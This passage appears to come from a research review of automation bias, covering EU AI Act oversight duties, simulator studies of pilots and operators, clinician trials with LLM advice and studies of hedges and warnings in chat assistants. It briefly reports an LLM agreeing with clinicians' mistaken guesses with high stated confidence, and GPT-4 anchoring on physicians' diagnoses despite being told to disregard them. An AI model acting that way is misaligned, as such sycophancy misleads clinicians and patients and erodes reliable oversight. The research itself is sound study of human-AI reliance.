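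Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report any serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

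Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, with shorter limits for deaths and the most widespread harm. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

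An error that a worker corrects in time is therefore not a serious incident, however bad the result could have been. NASA's system, by contrast, excludes accidents and collects reports of near misses, which might help prevent accidents. A deployer's monitoring could still pick up corrected errors, but only if workers report them.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An assistant that only drafts company briefs would not normally count as high-risk, so an employer whose workers use one would have none of these duties even then.

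## Measures tested in flight and control-room simulators

Researchers have used simulators to test ways of getting people to catch more of an automated system's errors. Some measures hold people accountable or train them, while others change what the automation displays or how long it stays on. Simulators suit these tests because researchers can decide when the automation fails and record what each person looked at. They need that record because a measure can make people check more without making them catch more errors.

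### Making people answerable

As noted earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found no significant benefit from holding pilots accountable for their performance.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had more success in *Accountability and automation bias*, a study of 181 people who were not pilots. Participants made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were held accountable for speed.

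The two results may be compatible. Pilots are accountable for their flights every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little, whereas laboratory volunteers normally aren't accountable for their work. Office workers are probably somewhere in between. The result for speed should concern employers who count finished briefs, because counting makes analysts accountable for speed, regardless of any instructions about care in the staff handbook. To make them accountable for accuracy, someone has to spend time comparing a sample of the briefs with the filings.

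*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Perhaps they checked the weaker aid more carefully, but the difference would also disappear if accountability made students do worse with the better aid. The test had only about 13 students for each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability.

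### A second person, instructions and prompts

Skitka tested three other measures at once on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew the simulation described earlier, in which the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than individuals. On average, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events. If partners' misses were independent, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). The pairs' results suggest that partners' misses are far from independent. The same may be true of an analyst and a colleague who also looks over the analyst's brief.

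The second measure was training. Skitka told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must verify, plus an explanation of the errors | 2.59 (43%) |

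Only the explanation made a significant difference. The third measure, showing half of the participants the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, had no effect. The word appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so it didn't indicate which instructions to check. A permanent notice under a chat window that the assistant can make mistakes has the same weakness.

None of the measures reduced the number of events that participants missed when the aid was silent. This is likely because catching an unannounced event requires constant watching, whereas a wrong instruction provides a moment to check, which someone who has heard about commission errors can use.

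Skitka counted only these two kinds of error, so the explanation could also have made students reject more correct instructions. It also seems to work less well on professionals. In a parallel experiment with airline crews, published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no benefit from training about automation bias or from prompts to verify. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training did not prevent it in the students either, since the best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a fall from 64% would be worth having if it lasted.

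### Practice with failures

Researchers in Berlin used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system to compare telling people that an automated aid can fail with letting them see it fail. The aid raises an alarm when something breaks and diagnoses the fault. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, so the researchers know which evidence each person opened.

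Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave some of their 24 participants practice sessions in which the aid made wrong diagnoses, and only told the rest that this could happen. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but the study was too small to show whether such practice also stops people from following a wrong diagnosis. The extra care seemed to be limited to checking diagnoses, since the same people did not check the system more often when there was no alarm.

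The group then tested practice with the opposite kind of failure, missed alarms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students to use the aid on ten faults. For about half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

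| | Only told about failures | Practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice made students much better at catching the first unannounced fault but hardly any better at catching the second. By then, the students who had not practiced had learned the same lesson on the job. Practice lets people learn it where a miss does no harm, which is valuable if the first miss at work could be serious. The drawback was that students who had practiced clicked through readings about a third more while nothing was wrong.

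Learning that the alarm could fail did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of them followed, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Those who had learned this apparently still believed the diagnoses. This is a sensible way to treat a machine with separate parts, but it means that training has to include every kind of failure that matters. An analyst who has practised finding wrong figures in an assistant's drafts may be no better at noticing that a draft leaves out a lawsuit.

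In this experiment, students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it did so right after opening everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

A larger experiment gives the best evidence that seeing a failure can stop people from following wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to find faults by hand and admitted only those who passed a test. They also warned everyone to always check the aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

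| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference in totals is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the students who saw the second failure soon after the first. When the failure came after 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The benefit may have worn off within two hours, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and students without an earlier failure also happened to do better in the longer session.

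The effect on checking lasted better. In the two groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly over time. The extra checking did not make their decisions slower. The gain was small because students who had just completed hours of manual training and heard a clear warning were already checking nearly everything.

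Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. A company that logs which filings its analysts open would count such people as careful checkers. To find out whether they had read a figure in a filing, the company would have to ask them what the figure was, much as Reichenbach and colleagues did.

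*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found simple practice ineffective. More time with an aid that works only gives people more experience of it being right. In variable-priority training, a more targeted kind of practice, people repeat the same set of tasks while the instructor changes which one matters most. This teaches them to move their attention between tasks deliberately, which addresses the competition for attention, but it doesn't show them what a wrong answer looks like.

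### Showing the problem or giving a command

Designers can also change the kind of advice an aid gives. Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail call for nearly opposite responses, and a pilot who treats one as the other can stall the aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icy conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond.

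Stalls fell from 30% without an aid to 18% with correct advice, and rose to 89% with wrong advice. Correct advice therefore saved 12 points and wrong advice cost 59. If w is the share of encounters in which the advice is wrong, the aid stops being useful when

12 × (1 – w) = 59 × w

which gives w = 12/71, or about 17%. An aid that is right four times out of five would cause more stalls than having none.

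Wrong advice was most harmful when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This is plausible because a command removes the need to choose a response. A pilot who is shown where the ice is still has to choose one, and while doing so may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display implies.

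Later evidence doesn't support a general rule, however. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that did more or less of the operator's work, and found complacency and automation bias whatever the degree of automation. The icing study, which had only nine pilots in each group, would predict an advantage for an aid that leaves more of the decision to the person. The 2012 paper didn't find that advantage, though it was not a repeat of the icing study.

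One possible explanation is that a status display also presents a conclusion. "Ice on the tail" can be as wrong as "reduce power", and a pilot who believes a false status will choose the wrong response even without a command. For an analyst, the status might be "revenue fell" and the command "cut the forecast". An analyst who sees only the status depends just as much on whether the assistant read the right column. Showing the analyst that column would help more.

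### Confidence that changes from case to case

Pilots usually know only how reliable an aid is overall, which doesn't help them decide whether to follow it in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a remedy on 30 instructor pilots, using an aid that detected icing with a neural network. Half the pilots learned only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continuously updated display of how confident the aid was.

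Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This matters because a pilot who has followed wrong advice can still save the aircraft if something prompts a change of mind in time.

An invented example, using the stall rates from the 2001 study, shows where the benefit could come from. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of encounters overall. It is confident in 80% of encounters and wrong in 2% of those. It is uncertain in the other 20% and wrong in 42% of those.

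| | Share of encounters | Stalls if pilots use the aid | Stalls if pilots ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is confident | 80% | 19% | 30% |
| Aid is uncertain | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| All encounters | 100% | 25% | 30% |

Pilots who know only the aid's overall reliability should use it every time, and will stall in 25% of encounters. Pilots who can see its confidence should ignore it when that confidence is low, which lowers the stall rate to about 22% even though the aid is no more accurate.

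All of this depends on the display showing lower confidence when the aid is wrong. If the displayed confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the aid would be wrong 10% of the time in both rows, and pilots who ignored the aid in a fifth of encounters would stall in about 26%, slightly worse than pilots with no confidence display. Pilots might also check less when the display showed high confidence, which this calculation leaves out.

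### Taking a task back for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested switching the automation off temporarily. Participants did the same tasks as in the 1993 experiments for three half-hour sessions, while an automatic routine watched the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group had to watch the engines without the routine for ten minutes before handing the task back to it. In another group, only people who had been missing too many of the routine's failures had to do this. The remaining participants had the routine throughout.

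Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a manual period detected significantly more failures afterward than people whose routine had stayed on throughout.

Working by hand may have reminded people what a failing engine looks like, or got them back into the habit of looking at the gauges. The comparison groups had no other kind of interruption, so part of the benefit could have come from a change of routine. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often people would need another one over a working week.

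Ten minutes in 90 is a moderate burden, and people had three manual tasks instead of two during that time. The version that applies only to poor monitors is less disruptive because good monitors can carry on. But it requires knowing how many failures each person has missed, and the researchers knew this only because they had planted the failures.

Regular turns at the task might also preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose, but the experiment was too short to test this.

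### Using these measures with a chat assistant

The next table sets out which measures reduced errors in simulators and what each would require in an office that uses a chat assistant.

| Measure | Fewer errors? | What an office would need |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for accuracy | Yes for non-pilots, no for pilots | Someone to check finished work |
| Second person | No | A reviewer who checks independently |
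| "Verify" prompt | No | A prompt that appears mainly on doubtful answers |
| Explanation of the errors | Students followed less wrong advice; crews did not benefit | Evidence to check answers against |
| Practice with failures | Yes, for the kind of failure experienced | Realistic planted errors of every important kind |
| Status instead of commands | Mixed | Source material the worker can interpret |
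| Updated confidence | Yes | Confidence that tracks accuracy |
| Periodic manual control | Yes | Work that people can still do by hand |

Practice with failures would be the easiest measure to copy. An employer can put last year's revenue figure into a training draft, let analysts miss it, and then show them the filing. Manual control is also possible, but the more time the assistant saves, the more time each manual brief adds. In Lijo's example, a brief takes 90 minutes by hand and 34 with the assistant, including a proper check. An analyst who wrote every ninth brief by hand would average about 40 minutes per brief, less than half the time it takes without the assistant.

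Most of the other measures relied on the simulator having a reliable source to check the aid against. Participants in Skitka's experiments knew that the gauges and map on the same screen as the aid were always right. An analyst can check a revenue number against the company's filing, and a link to the right line would make this nearly as quick as checking a gauge. But if an assistant gives an opinion about which of the company's risks matter most, even an analyst who is accountable for that opinion and knows about commission errors may have nothing to check it against.

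A trustworthy confidence signal is even harder to supply, and confident wording is no substitute for one. If an assistant attaches a confidence level to its answers, an employer can test those levels by checking a few hundred answers against their sources and comparing the error rates at each level. The employer has to test each kind of work separately, because a signal that is reliable for figures copied from filings may be useless for forecasts.

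## Measures tested with clinicians

Researchers have tried several ways to help clinicians catch wrong advice from an AI, including a signal of the AI's confidence in each case, like the one that helped pilots in icing conditions. Most of these measures take extra time, and some could lead physicians to reject good advice.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues found that wrong GPT-4o advice misled trained physicians. They tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases, along with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that the physicians could open or ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

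A randomly chosen group also received a nudge, a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to decide. These physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and each recommendation came with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registration record, the light's colour depended on three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), which each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. If the usual accuracy is 80%, ratings of 90%, 85% and 60% give a red light because they average 78%. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 95% give an orange light.

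Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the size of the drop in scores that planted errors caused in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different models and different people. Both groups were scheduled for sessions of about 75 minutes, so the gain probably didn't depend on extra time.

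The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong recommendations. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it also made physicians doubt good advice and lose 4 points when the advice was right, the gain on wrong advice was about 19 points. A hospital would want to know whether the nudge makes physicians doubt good advice, and the average alone doesn't show this.

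The trial also can't show which part of the nudge worked, because physicians got either both the light and the figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy, or neither. The light is more likely to have worked. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so, like the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulation, it doesn't help users choose what to check.

### Whether the light would work in a hospital

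A hospital could build such a signal today by sending every recommendation to three models and averaging their ratings. This would cost a little money and add a short wait. It is harder to know whether the light would turn red for the right cases.

The researchers wrote the errors in the trial. A model may easily spot a mistake that a person inserted, because it would not have made that mistake itself. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be harder to spot. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, so in ordinary use it would be rating its own advice, and the other two models may have learned the same misconception from similar text. If each model misses 30% of errors, the share missed by all three is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) when their misses are independent, but 30% when they all miss the same errors.

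A high confidence rating on a wrong answer could do more harm than no rating. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that when a model agrees with a clinician's mistaken guess, its high stated confidence may persuade the clinician that the guess was right.

If the three models could reliably recognise bad recommendations, the hospital could withhold them or have ChatGPT redo them, and no physician would need to see a red light. The remaining errors would be the ones the models missed, which physicians would see with an orange or green light. The trial is good evidence that physicians respond to a signal that works, but it provides little evidence about how many of these remaining errors they would catch.

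### Who gives an opinion first

Another approach is to have physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 US physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The trial used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the chat, read the AI's analysis and then kept or revised their answers. For either group, the AI could also compare its opinion with the clinician's, listing where they agreed and commenting on each diagnosis.

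| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did without it. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Answering before seeing the AI's opinion also took longer, by 92 seconds per case once the researchers left out six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

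(The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later consulted the AI. Their gain of 7 points therefore includes any benefit from simply looking at the case again.)

This result is only weak evidence against answering first, because the trial had no planted errors and the AI was usually right. Under those conditions, anything that gets physicians to accept more advice will raise their scores, even if they catch fewer errors. The nearest thing to a measure of harm comes from the group that answered first, whose score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

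Everett and colleagues also found anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion encountered, in the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not, even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's answer. A physician may then mistake the AI's agreement for an independent opinion.

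A simple remedy for that problem, in principle, is software that has the AI analyse the case before receiving the physician's answer and hides the analysis until the physician has committed to an answer.

Everett and colleagues only suspected that physicians anchor on the AI. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* with 153 primary care physicians, who each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs. Some answered before seeing an AI's suggestion and again after seeing it, while the others answered with the suggestion visible and again once it was hidden.

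The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, but it seemed to affect who repeated the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. When the AI explained its suggestion in words, showing the suggestion first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, calls the order in which physicians see information the weak point in their resistance to bad advice.

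I would not put much weight on the 19 points.

The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Physicians could also be labeled deferential without having deferred to the AI. Without AI, these physicians named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still have a 78% chance of getting both of two hard cases wrong (0.885 × 0.885), and could be counted as deferential as a result.

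Neither trial shows which order is better, because the answer depends on how often the AI is wrong. If, hypothetically, showing the AI's opinion first made physicians 5 points more accurate when it was right and 20 points less accurate when it was wrong, AI-first would be the better policy as long as fewer than 20% of its opinions were wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports a possible compromise from the skin study's researchers, in which the physician proposes a diagnosis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

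### Two readers who work separately

Many breast-screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. A second reading catches more errors only to the extent that the two readers miss different things, and software can reduce that advantage if both use it.

In the mammogram experiment described earlier, readers detected 46% of unmarked cancers without the software and 21% with it. The next table shows what pairs of such readers would detect, calculated from these rates, if their misses were independent.

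| | Unmarked cancers found by at least one reader |
|---|---|
| Neither reader uses the software | 71% |
| One reader uses it | 57% |
| Both readers use it | 38% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured in a trial, and they overstate how many cancers the pairs would catch, because a faint cancer is hard for both readers to see. They also cover only the cancers that the software missed, and a reader without the software may do worse on the cancers it marks. Still, they suggest that one of the two readers should work without seeing the software's marks, so that its omissions don't affect both.

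A second reader doubles the reading time and can add false alarms. If each reader would wrongly call back 5% of healthy women, and one reader's suspicion is enough for a callback, a pair could call back almost 10%. Sending disagreements to a third reader reduces false alarms, but the third reader can overrule the reader who was right.

An AI can replace one reader if it forms its opinion separately. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 would not have met this condition when it had already seen the physician's diagnoses.

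### Explanations

Regulators and developers have often hoped that an AI's explanations would help clinicians see when it was wrong. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 US hospital clinicians, who judged the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI's predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

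| | Prediction only | With image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | –11.3 points | –9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the 73% accuracy that clinicians achieved without AI. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points, and explanations recovered about 2 of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jabbour argues in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch of lung shows where the model found its evidence, but not why that patch should indicate pneumonia.

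Later studies of image explanations found small gains at best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when explanations were added, but the gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations raised accuracy among 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points over predictions alone, although 20 of them did worse. Neither result is broken down by whether the AI's advice was right or wrong.

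Written explanations are closer to what a chat assistant offers. Xu and colleagues compared them with plain predictions, heat maps and similar images, and also tested 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. With written explanations, right advice raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 points instead of 8.6, and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1 points instead of 14.6. By those figures, adding the explanation improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about 42% of the time, even though people catch fewer of its errors.

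Physicians in the same study gained the most from plain predictions and the least from written explanations, but the difference was not significant. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts' resilience. That may be part of the reason, since medical students deferred more on the same task. But the physicians were initially right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much.

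The format of a written explanation may matter more than whether one is given. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The ranges in the table show how the results varied depending on whether the explanation was correct.

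| | Diagnosis only | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% (top choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed it when wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain over radiologists without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |

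Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the AI's errors. That is true compared with the ranked list, whose top choice radiologists followed most of the time even when it was wrong. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by getting them to accept correct advice and by making GPT-4 more accurate.

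The figures for wrong advice rest on few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with the diagnosis alone. The poor result for the ranked list is still surprising, since considering several diagnoses is standard medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop thinking of other conditions because a list of five looks complete.

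Citations have a similar double effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's right one 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But apparent support was also associated with giving up right answers. When the AI's answers seemed to have support, physicians corrected 93 of their own errors and abandoned 15 right answers. An employer might accept that trade-off, but citations did not make these physicians better at catching the AI's errors.

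Physicians' confidence does not indicate whether the AI is helping them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. They became more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Prescribing alerts

Prescribing software warned clinicians about dangerous medicines long before chatbots offered diagnoses. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) noted that such systems tended to improve clinicians' performance, but that relatively little was known about the effects of inaccurate advice. In an experiment by Goddard and colleagues, general practitioners changed right prescriptions to wrong ones after seeing incorrect advice.

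Lyell and colleagues tested alerts on medical students. The alerts linked to a drug reference, and students had to give a reason to override one. Most still followed the false alerts, perhaps because removing the medicine required no reason and was therefore less work than overriding the alert. Asking for a reason either way might help, but it would also make handling every correct alert take longer.

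In that experiment, the correct alerts all concerned serious dangers, and students rarely overrode them. But hospital software produces many alerts about minor risks, and clinicians who see enough of these start dismissing alerts without reading them. This alert fatigue is a form of under-reliance, and the usual remedy is to show fewer alerts.

In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. A sensitive system flags 9 of them along with 99 safe ones, and clinicians, tired of false alarms, act on 30% of its alerts. A stricter system flags 8 dangerous prescriptions and 20 safe ones, and clinicians act on 80% of its alerts.

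| | Sensitive system | Stricter system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 108 | 28 |
| Dangerous prescriptions stopped | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Safe prescriptions stopped | 29.7 | 16.0 |

The stricter system does better on both counts and interrupts clinicians about a quarter as often. But it fails to flag two dangerous prescriptions instead of one, and clinicians who trust it may assume an unflagged prescription is safe. The designer of a chat assistant that marks passages for the user to verify would face the same trade-off.

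A default avoids interrupting the clinician. *Details Matter* reports that when prescribing software selected the generic version of a drug unless the clinician chose otherwise, generic prescribing rose from 40% to 96% in a month. Defaults work because most people leave them alone, so a default that is wrong for a particular patient may go uncorrected. Gemma Altinger, who led a study of treatment prompts in electronic records, likewise warns in RheumNow's *Can EMR treatment suggestions improve decision making* that prompts based on outdated evidence could do more harm than good.

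### Written cases and real patients

Generic prescribing rose in clinical practice, but most of the trials above used written cases or single images. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues worked from a scan and a description averaging 55 words. Physicians in the skin study saw a photograph without the patient's age or history.

Written cases can make the AI look better than it would be on a ward, since language models learn from text that includes many such cases. They can also make its errors easier to catch, because the evidence against them may already be on the page. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI said a patient had a fever, but one physician noticed that the case recorded a temperature of 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold. The physician pointed this out and the AI withdrew the claim. With a real patient, the finding that contradicts the AI may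 come from a question nobody has asked or a test nobody has ordered, and a physician who accepts the AI's diagnosis has less reason to look for it.

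## Measures tested on users of chat and coding assistants

Many chat windows include a small-print warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Researchers have tested this warning, and several more demanding measures against over-reliance, on people who use AI to answer questions, write and program.

### Warnings that the assistant can make mistakes

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

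Students with the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those without it. The trial could have missed a fairly large effect, because the 95% confidence interval for students with the warning runs from roughly 8% to 32%.

The study also measured how often students took advice, not how often they caught errors. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. The students also took little advice to begin with, moving an average of 15% of the way towards the adviser's answer, about half as far as people in earlier experiments on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already too low for a warning to reduce it much further.

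A warning might therefore be more useful to people who accept most of what an assistant tells them. But Skitka's flight simulation gives little reason to expect this, since the word "Verify" made no difference to students who often followed wrong instructions.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the review mentioned earlier, is about assistants that an organisation provides, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. It found few studies of such assistants. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. In one experiment it describes, Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate quantities with AI advice. A permanent disclaimer reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

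That distinction matters a lot when most answers are right. Suppose an assistant gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a disclaimer makes workers reject an extra 10% of answers at random. They would catch 10 more errors but also reject 90 more right answers.

The review finds warnings about particular weaknesses more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong, and this improved error detection in three domains. An employer could similarly warn the analyst with the wrong revenue number that the assistant sometimes reads the previous year's column, but only if somebody has reported that error.

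### "I'm not sure, but"

An assistant can also express doubt about a single answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. These were adapted from Microsoft Copilot's answers, and half were wrong. All participants could also search the web.

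One group saw the answers unchanged. A second group saw half of the answers with a first-person hedge at the start, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third saw half with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table shows how often participants ended up with the right answer.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
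| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

Over all eight questions, people in the first-person group were right 72.8% of the time, significantly more often than people whose AI never hedged, who were right 63.9% of the time. The impersonal group was right 67.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than the group without hedges. The breakdown in the table is exploratory, but it suggests that hedges helped people reject wrong answers. People without any AI still avoided more of these errors than any group that had it.

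The hedges appeared at random, on right and wrong answers alike, so they contained no information about which answers to doubt. They raised accuracy because half of the answers were wrong, which made almost any extra doubt worthwhile. In the first-person group, a hedge cost 3.0 percentage points on right answers and gained 8.4 on wrong ones. If those effects held for an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time, hedging every answer would change accuracy by

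0.10 × 8.4 – 0.90 × 3.0, or about –1.9 points

If an assistant hedged 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, accuracy would instead rise by about 0.4 points. This requires reliable estimates of how likely each answer is to be wrong, which Ibrahim and colleagues note are still hard to compute for language models.

People rely more on an AI's answer when it is worded confidently, whether or not the model has grounds for confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. They did so 4% of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". When it began "I would answer it's", which doesn't claim certainty, they still relied on it 68% of the time.

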